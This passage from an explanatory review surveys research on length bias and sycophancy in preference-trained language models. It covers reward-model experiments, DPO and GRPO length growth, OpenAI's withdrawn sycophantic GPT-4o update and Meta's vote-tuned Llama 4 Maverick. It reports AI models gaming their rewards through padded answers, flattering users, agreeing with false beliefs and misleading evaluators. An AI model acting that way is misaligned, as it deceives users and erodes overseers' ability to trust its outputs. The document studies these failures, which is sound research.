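The 2% figure is based on limited data, because few of the trained policy's WebGPT answers were as short as the starting model's, and most length bands contained answers from only one of the two models. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for a policy trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, whose answers averaged 120 tokens. The share rose to 15%, though the total gain was only 0.20 points. Both figures measure the reward model's scores, not answer quality. If an answer improves because it adds a useful explanation, this method counts the improvement as an effect of length.

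### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues next removed the learned reward and trained a policy on a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, one of 100 tokens scores 0.64, and one of 200 scores 0.72. One version of the experiment kept the usual KL penalty and another removed it. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers from the starting model, without further training.

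A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

| Method | WebGPT, average tokens | WebGPT, win rate | RLCD, average tokens | RLCD, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with learned reward | 230 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| PPO with length reward | 118 | 56% | 98 | 64% |
| PPO with length reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 163 | 51% |
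| Longest of eight answers | 141 | 48% | 117 | 52% |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the learned reward and the length formula did about equally well. On Stack the results were also close, at 58% and 59%. By this measure, a reward learned from thousands of preference labels improved the policy little more than one based only on token count.

The simulated judges responded to more than length, though. On WebGPT, training on length produced answers only 18 tokens longer than the starting model's, yet they won more often than the longest of eight samples, which were longer still. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler moves a policy far from its starting model, so the penalty favors more natural ways to lengthen an answer, such as adding description. Rewarding length may therefore have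 improved some answers by accident.

### Why a slight imbalance can dominate the reward

A weak preference of 55.7% can produce a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward because the correlation also depends on what else the reward model has learned. Suppose differences in length move the reward by a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and differences in everything else about an answer move it by a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between length and reward is 0.2. If the model has learned so little else that the other qualities move the reward by only 0.19 points, the correlation is 0.72, even though the reward for length is the same.

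Singhal and colleagues found signs that the reward models had learned little besides length. They trained each model for five passes over its data and, after the first pass, recorded how far it scored the preferred answer in every training pair above the rejected one. For most pairs this difference stayed near zero, so the model never became confident about which answer people had preferred. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average difference and calculated how often people had preferred the longer answer in each group.

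The reward model's confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, whether they were right or wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where length also explained most of the gain from PPO. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the winner, may have disproportionately affected training.

This is evidence of a model shortcut, but it doesn't show how much the reward exaggerated the annotators' preference. Any model that relies on length will be wrong about pairs in which the shorter answer won. The 0.82-point rise in reward corresponds to a 69% predicted chance that a trained answer would beat one from the starting model. That is well above 55.7%, but the trained answers were more than twice as long, and annotators may favour length more when the difference in length is large. Comparing the reward with annotators' choices on pairs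 with equally large length differences would measure any exaggeration.

RLCD gives better evidence that length bias can arise without annotators. The longer answer won 63.1% of RLCD's comparisons, the highest share of the three datasets, because answers written to be helpful tended to be longer than answers written to be unhelpful. The reward had a correlation of 0.67 with length, and PPO raised the average answer from 59 tokens to 94.

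### Attempts to keep answers short

If imbalanced labels cause the bias, balancing them should reduce it. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in answer length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer and shorter answers won equally often in each group. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

| Dataset | Longer answer won, before balancing | Correlation with length, before | Correlation with length, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
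|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length but still predicted many of the votes. The policy trained on that reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. The simulated judges preferred its answers 57% of the time over those from the standard PPO policy.

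On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance, and the researchers report no policy trained on it. The labels may have contained little information about quality, or a model of this size may have been unable to learn it from fewer than 20,000 pairs. Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were generally only slightly more accurate, so size was probably not the main obstacle.

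On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues see this as a sign that length bias can be hard to eliminate, though some of the correlation might be legitimate because useful details make answers longer. The policy's average length fell only from 94 tokens to 82, and its answers lost to those from standard PPO 56% of the time.

An intervention that did not target length worked better on WebGPT. The researchers added pairs in which an answer to the right question beat an answer taken from a different question, which made relevance easy for the reward model to learn. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, its accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%, and PPO produced answers averaging 139 tokens. The simulated judges rated these answers about as highly as the standard policy's 230-token answers. The result fits the idea that length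 dominates when a reward model has little else to learn from. On RLCD, however, the same change lengthened the policy's answers to 112 tokens and lowered their quality.

The researchers also left the reward model alone and changed PPO:

| Change to PPO on WebGPT | Average tokens | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 50% |
| Rescale rewards to a steady spread | 128 | 49% |
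| Skip updates from long answers | 127 | 48% |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120 | 45% |

Rescaling the rewards removed about 100 tokens with no measurable loss, so most of the extra length gave no benefit that the judges could detect. Every policy that trained successfully with one of these changes still wrote longer answers than its starting model. Penalizing length directly made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, where the policy's reward stopped improving. The penalty worked on RLCD but reduced quality somewhat.

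### Evidence from other human labels

Singhal and colleagues base their conclusions about annotators on a single dataset and on judgments by a panel of language models rather than people. They acknowledge that these models may themselves prefer long answers. The base model was also small and the answers short by current standards.

They ran one more test with human labels, training a reward model on annotators' judgments of harmlessness from Anthropic's data. The correlation between its scores and answer length was about −0.3, perhaps because a brief refusal is often the safest answer. PPO with this reward did not lengthen the policy's answers, although they eventually began to look strange. PPO therefore doesn't always make answers longer, and how length changes depends at least partly on what the reward favours.

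*Loose lips sink ships* trained three 7-billion-parameter policies on Anthropic's combined data for helpfulness and harmlessness. The growth in length was smaller than on WebGPT:

| Starting model | Correlation between reward and length | Growth in length after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 2% |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 7% |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 34% |

The policy with the weakest correlation had the largest increase in answer length, so the correlation on existing answers is a poor predictor of how much training will lengthen them. The starting model also matters because it determines which long answers the policy can easily find. With a reward model designed to ignore length, the Alpaca-based policy's answers grew 14% longer instead of 34%. Human evaluators preferred them to standard PPO's answers about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper describes its human evaluation as limited,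 but the evaluation supports the simulated result that most of the extra length was unnecessary.

In a separate run on summaries of Reddit posts, the average summary length was 51 with a KL penalty of 0.05 and 220 without the penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

### Length growth under DPO

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, DPO also lengthened answers in all three settings, though less than PPO did.

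| Dataset | Starting model | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 164 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 248 tokens | 257 tokens |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 68 tokens | 94 tokens |

On WebGPT, the reward implied by the DPO policy predicted 57% of annotators' choices, while the separate reward model predicted 62%. Removing the reward model therefore didn't help the policy learn what annotators valued.

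DPO also favours long answers for a mechanical reason. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if training makes every token 1% more likely, a 100-token answer gains about 1 point and a 200-token answer gains about 2. When the preferred answers are systematically longer, DPO can therefore lower its loss through small changes to many tokens, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that DPO's updates then encourage verbosity. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides the sum by the number of tokens, so both answers would gain about 0.01. This removes the advantage of having more tokens, but any preference annotators had for long answers remains in the labels.

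Length becomes harder to control over repeated rounds of training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two standard remedies over several rounds of DPO. One subtracts a length penalty from the reward, and the other adds a length term to DPO's loss. Both had only a limited effect on length. The paper's method, which tries to keep the mix of preferred features from drifting between rounds, reduced length more.

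### Newer reward models

Newer reward models predict preferences much better than Singhal's did, but a policy can still exploit their bias toward longer responses. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with Skywork's Llama-based reward model, comparing ordinary GRPO with a version that rescales the reward according to length. The two benchmarks in the table, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, both use language models as judges.

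| Model and method | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

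GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers in every case, much as PPO had on WebGPT. But the rescaled reward produced similar or better scores with little or no increase in length on the 8-billion-parameter model, so the policy must have learned something from the reward model besides length. For newer systems, this weakens Singhal and colleagues' suggestion that length explains most of the improvement from RLHF, though it confirms that training still makes answers longer.

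The result also shows that testing a reward model on existing answers can mislead developers. Fein and colleagues had found that Skywork's Llama model penalised padding in solutions to school mathematics problems. From that test alone, a developer might have expected training to make answers shorter.

Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length:

rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α · length/average length)

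The average covers the policy's current answers to the same prompt, and α is about one third. An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and an answer twice as long keeps 60%. Halving the length of an average answer raises the share to about 86%, which adds 0.1 points if the original reward was 0.9 but only 0.02 if it was 0.2. With a fixed penalty, shortening either answer would raise its reward by the same amount, so a policy could score well with short answers that aren't good. In the researchers' own comparison, fixed penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

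Lamparth and colleagues used a fixed penalty with the same reward model. Averaged over four runs at each setting, the strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170 compared with no penalty and lowered accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%, while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues didn't report stated confidence or sycophancy, so their rescaled reward could have side effects that the benchmark scores don't measure.

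Lamparth and colleagues also found that corrections can appear to work when answers to many prompts are pooled, yet fail among answers to the same prompt. They retested a published method that subtracts a fitted length curve from the reward. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original dependence on length. Because a policy learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, the pooled figure can hide the bias that will affect training.

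*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes the same problem in a much larger training run. Its reward models compared long chains of reasoning and preferred longer ones regardless of quality. Testing and correcting the reward models in advance often failed to prevent this bias, so the developers monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer but the reasoning model was not solving more tasks. This is one developer's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the smaller experiments about when the bias appears.

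### Length without a learned reward

Answers can also get longer in training when an automatic check supplies the reward, with no annotator or reward model involved. *Cliff* (2026) analyses how GRPO affects answer length when the reward depends only on correctness. Every token in an answer receives the same training signal, which is positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong.

Suppose GRPO compares two correct answers of 300 tokens each with two wrong answers of 200 tokens each. If each token counts +1 in a correct answer and −1 in a wrong one, the total is 600 − 400 = +200, and the policy moves towards longer answers. If the lengths were swapped, the total would be −200 and answers would get shorter. Padding alone doesn't raise this reward, because it doesn't make an answer correct, whereas it may directly raise the score from a learned reward model.

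*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which the training data determined whether answers became longer or shorter. A model that handles images and text gave much shorter answers when trained on the ViRL39k dataset, but its answers grew when the researchers added a set of mathematics problems. The paper also argues that the loss functions of GRPO and similar algorithms can favour certain lengths, independently of the reward. *Cliff*'s analysis doesn't find this preference in GRPO, so the details of how an algorithm weights each token may matter.

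Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using GRPO with correctness as the reward, and in a single run its answers became longer on one benchmark and shorter on another. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it used 25% more tokens with no change in accuracy. On harder competition problems from 2024, it used 16% fewer tokens and solved more problems. Longer answers after training are therefore not enough to show that annotators used length as a shortcut. Researchers also need to know what the reward measured and whether a different reward would have produced the same growth.

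### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because it takes several forms, and training can increase some while reducing others. Sharma and colleagues tested three of these forms using the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. That model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness, including the data in their regression, and on AI judgments of harmlessness.

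- Feedback sycophancy is giving more favourable comments on an argument when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to match the user's stated belief.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it.

The researchers first used best-of-N sampling, choosing among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N grew, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. They then measured Claude 2 during reinforcement learning against the same reward model, and feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. In a third test, a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained against a different reward model showed more feedback and answer sycophancy, with no clear trend in mimicry.

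Mimicry thus went in opposite directions in the two tests, although both used the same reward model. The tests started from different models, and reinforcement learning changed the policy using a broad mix of prompts, while the other test selected among answers to the test questions. Whether a reward model increases sycophancy therefore depends partly on how developers use it, as expected from the amplification formula.

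Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed to the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it. That holds only if the training prompts gave the policy enough chances to be sycophantic, and they don't report how often users in those prompts stated a mistaken belief.

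To test whether a better reward was available, the researchers began each conversation they gave the reward model with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N selection with this exchange consistently produced less sycophancy than selection with the ordinary scores. The reward model's weights were the same in both cases, so it could distinguish honest answers from flattering ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores gave that distinction too little weight.

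The same reward model also scored answers to the 266 misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues had shown to crowdworkers. It scored the persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so this figure may reflect a bias toward detail as much as one toward agreement. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time.

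Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy overall, but often failed to pick a correction when one was available. The researchers instructed a model to agree with each misconception, drew 4,096 answers and kept the one with the highest score. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. Always selecting a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of misconceptions for which the model had apparently produced no correction.

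Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length might favour endorsement. In the team's own training runs, however, stronger length penalties produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

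### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that as a model is optimised against a reward model, the reward score and the answer quality it is meant to measure rise together at first. With further optimisation, quality declines while the score keeps rising.

Suppose, for example, that the reward rises by 0.2 for every 100 words in a response. True quality rises at the same rate up to 300 words, then falls by 0.1 for every further 100 words because readers have to search through padding. At 300 words, reward and quality are both 0.6. At 900 words, the reward is 1.8 but quality is back at zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

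Singhal and colleagues' policies had not clearly passed the point where more training does harm, since the simulated judges still preferred them to the starting models. The smaller Qwen3 policy may have passed it on AlpacaEval, where its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers became 2.7 times as long. But its Arena-Hard score rose in the same run, so the point can depend on the questions and on how the judges treat length.

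Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that human evaluators approved of more answers after RLHF, although the answers were not correct more often. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement on questions the judges can't check, even when the judges are people.

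## Evidence from deployed assistants

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users had seemed to like the update in a trial, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

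OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains model updates. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour. The finished model depends on which signals OpenAI chooses and how much weight it gives each one.

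The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries different information from a preference label. The user sees only one answer, usually wrote the question, and rates the answer only if they choose to. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users have little reason to press thumbs-down when an answer confirms their false belief. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts would apply to these ratings too.

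Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks:

- Offline tests, which measure skills and behaviour on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

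OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's negative impressions. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the test partly measured the same kind of feedback that training had used as a reward.

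The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

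OpenAI could check its own records for the dates, the new reward signal, the test results and the launch decision, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is more tentative.

| Explanation | How OpenAI qualified it |
|---|---|
| Changes that had each looked beneficial made the model sycophantic in combination | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
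| User feedback favoured agreeable answers and amplified the shift | It "can sometimes" favour them, "likely" amplifying the shift |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI's first and simpler explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how OpenAI teaches its models, whereas the second post called the thumbs signal an addition in this update. Both can be true if earlier updates used the data differently, but OpenAI doesn't say how they used it.

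Neither post reports a training run that left out only the thumbs signal. OpenAI also hasn't said how it weighted the signals or where the main one came from. If the main signal came partly from annotators' preference labels, human judgments were restraining sycophancy as well as encouraging it.

A small example shows how changing the weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.22 points lower overall. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.10 points higher. At β = 10, an ideal policy that started out evenly split between the two answers would choose the flattering one 10% of the time with the first weights and 73% with the second. This increase comes from the weights alone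 and requires no change in either signal or in how much people like flattery.

### A model entered to win votes

In the same month, Meta entered a customised model in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the release of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April and gave a rating of 1417 on the site for "an experimental chat version". That put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different version for download.

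Meta described the experimental version in its materials as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with many custom variants and that this one also performed well on the site. The Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Verge notes that the entry didn't explicitly break the site's rules.

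The operators then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second to fifth under the Arena's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. The standard version ranked 32nd when the operators tested it.

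The drop to fifth place suggests that the experimental model got some of its votes for its style. The standard version's much lower rank suggests it also lacked other things voters liked, such as a friendlier tone or better content. Ranks are a crude measure, though, and The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal. A different system prompt probably doesn't explain the gap, because Interconnects' *Llama 4* notes that people found Maverick behaved drastically differently on other services even with the prompt Meta recommended.

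*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, or 43 including the site's separate ranking for vision models. Picking the variant that wins the most votes is a form of best-of-N selection that compares whole models instead of single answers. These counts don't show whether Meta chose its experimental version this way.

Such a selection can raise a rating partly by luck. In its reply to the paper, Arena (the site's current name) estimated this effect at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%. It added that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

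New votes would not remove an advantage that came from appealing to voters' shortcuts. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best variant will typically be about 40 points above the average, and further votes will confirm its lead whether it is more accurate or just more cheerful. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, but that follows only if voters can recognise the better answer. The Decoder also quotes Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences.

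The Maverick case is good evidence that a developer can tailor a model to public votes, and that longer, more decorated answers may be part of the result. Because Meta deliberately customised the experimental version for conversation, the case offers little evidence that shortcuts enter an assistant by accident. Meta describes Maverick's main training as light training on example answers, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO for "corner cases related to model response quality". It doesn't say who or what supplied the preferences, or how the experimental version's training differed.

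The site has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a ranking for a model shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Developers may still test several variants in private. Arena gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models, so public votes can still influence the models people use.

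### Rubrics for an automated judge

The two incidents involved many simultaneous changes, most of them undisclosed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead changed one factor at a time. Their first experiment varied the rubric of an automated judge that supplied the rewards for Llama 3.2 3B. Rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that emphasised opposite values.

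An automated search picked the 20 values from 3,602 found in a catalogue of real conversations between people and AI. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

By the end of training, the gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. A neutral rubric shows how much of the problem this explains:

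| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 2 percentage points, from close to 38%. Most of the agreement therefore had another source, such as the starting model or the neutral judge. Both had already gone through a developer's training, so human labels may have influenced them indirectly.

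With 20 randomly selected values, the gaps went in both directions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the mechanism can work, not as an estimate of how much sycophancy it causes in deployed assistants. The experiment also covered only one model and one training algorithm.

### A user profile in front of the question

In their second experiment, which involved no training, the researchers gave 14 existing models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement with particular fictional users. Each model answered the same messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. For example, if a message makes a doubtful claim about a medicine, a profile describing someone who distrusts doctors suggests what the user would like to hear.

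Some versions of the test put a conversation of about 32,000 tokens between the profile and the message, and others used a conversation without a profile. The technical conversations consisted of unrelated questions and answers about mathematics, science and code.

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
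| Matching profile, then a conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect didn't come simply from having a profile in the prompt. Conversations with personal content raised agreement even when they came from a different fictional user. These results fit OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

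The models' weights stayed fixed, so the added text must have caused the changes. But the models may respond to a profile this way because earlier training rewarded answers that suited the user. The experiment does not show whether they learned this from annotators' choices.

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. These differences are far larger than the average effect of a profile, which suggests that developers' training choices matter a great deal. The rates near zero also suggest that preference labels don't inevitably produce frequent sycophancy, though those models' developers may have used no such labels or corrected for their effects.

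The way the user wrote also affected how often the models agreed inappropriately. Without a profile, the models' average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

The 6.97 points can't be used to predict the effect in ordinary use, because the personas were synthetic, the messages were deliberately difficult, and each model gave only one reply to a prewritten message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, since a real assistant's memory may be patchy or irrelevant. The figures of 2.95 and 6.97 also don't show that personalisation matters more than twice as much as rubrics, because the first compares opposite rubrics in a 3-billion-parameter model and the second compares a profile with no profile in 14 different models.

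### Sycophancy in newer models

Developers have since reported lower rates of sycophancy. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores on its page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Lower scores mean less sycophancy, and the main model's score was 64% below GPT-4o's. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists similar reductions for the main model in live use, of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are second-hand figures for models from 2025, but it is encouraging that sycophancy fell both on fixed questions and in real conversations.

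*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) measures sycophancy in 37,657 real conversations in which people asked Anthropic's assistant Claude for advice about their lives. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate for conversations about spirituality is 38%, according to a passage from the study that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes.

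An automatic classifier produced these figures by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The rates could be too high or too low if the classifier mislabels tactful answers. In a conversation about a partner's behaviour, it also has only one person's account, so it can't always determine whether agreement was deserved.

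Anthropic used the research in training two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave models the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and graded how they continued. The two newer models were significantly less sycophantic. The test may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Anthropic chose conversations in which older versions had failed. The result still suggests that training aimed at sycophancy can reduce it, whatever its cause.

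Less sycophancy can come with more discouragement. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that tracked only sycophancy would have missed this increase. Voters in Chatbot Arena strongly disliked unwarranted challenges, so preference labels might have helped limit this side effect.

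Most of these figures come from the companies that built the models. Anthropic's 2025 tests of OpenAI's models alongside its own are a partial exception. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about harms from sycophancy and misuse with every model except OpenAI's o3. The tests used simulated conversations and models from early summer 2025, so they don't describe current products. The profile experiment's 2026 result, a range of 0.18% to 47.88%, came from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of the researchers worked at Meta, which made two of the models.

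Verbosity needs to be measured separately, because Anthropic's classifier measures frankness and proportionate praise, and an assistant can pass on both while repeating itself for several paragraphs. Length is also hard to judge from public comparisons. The contests with the experimental Maverick recorded longer answers and which answers won, but not how many of the extra words readers needed.

### Whether people still prefer agreeable answers

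Users' first reactions favoured both April 2025 models. People in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, and Arena voters ranked the experimental Maverick second. Neither result isolates the effect of sycophancy or length, since each model differed from its rivals in many other ways.

Larger collections of choices show a weaker preference for sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues examined four preference datasets for social sycophancy, which includes protecting a user's self-image. Preferred answers were significantly more sycophantic than rejected ones, but the differences were small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found similarly modest gaps in their own analysis of preference data.

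Users' preferences may change over months of use. For example, someone who gives a compliment a thumbs-up may find similar compliments irritating within days. OpenAI admitted in its first post that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with such a change in preferences, but also with a simpler explanation. The trial involved few people, and the full release may have reached many who disliked the model from the start.

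People may also like an assistant that is bad for them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite another paper by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), which reports that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to behave prosocially and more dependent. Long-term satisfaction would also be an incomplete target, because a dependent user may be satisfied. To find out what people prefer after experience, researchers could assign them a frank or an agreeable version of the same assistant for several weeks and then let them choose which to keep.

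### Why these cases don't isolate a cause

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update involves several changes that were harmful only in combination. Suppose frank answers initially have a combined reward 0.20 points higher than flattering ones, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.08 points. Frank answers are 0.12 points ahead after one change and 0.04 ahead after two, but after all three, flattering answers lead by 0.04.

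Training would still discourage flattery after any one of the three changes alone, so a developer who tried them separately might approve all three. Removing any one from the finished update would also fix the problem, so each could look like the cause. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight combinations of changes and test it for sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might be necessary for the failure but not sufficient.

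Outsiders can't run that experiment because they lack the labels, the reward signals and the weights. Newer documents don't make up for this. The short section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning but doesn't list the rewards. Elsewhere the card attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers. An outsider who found less sycophancy in Astra than in an earlier model therefore couldn't attribute the difference to any one of them.

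A model's name doesn't identify exactly what is being tested. The experimental and standard versions of Maverick had the same name, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it replaced the model. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday 26 April and again early on Monday could have found less flattery and concluded that the model had changed, when only the system prompt had.
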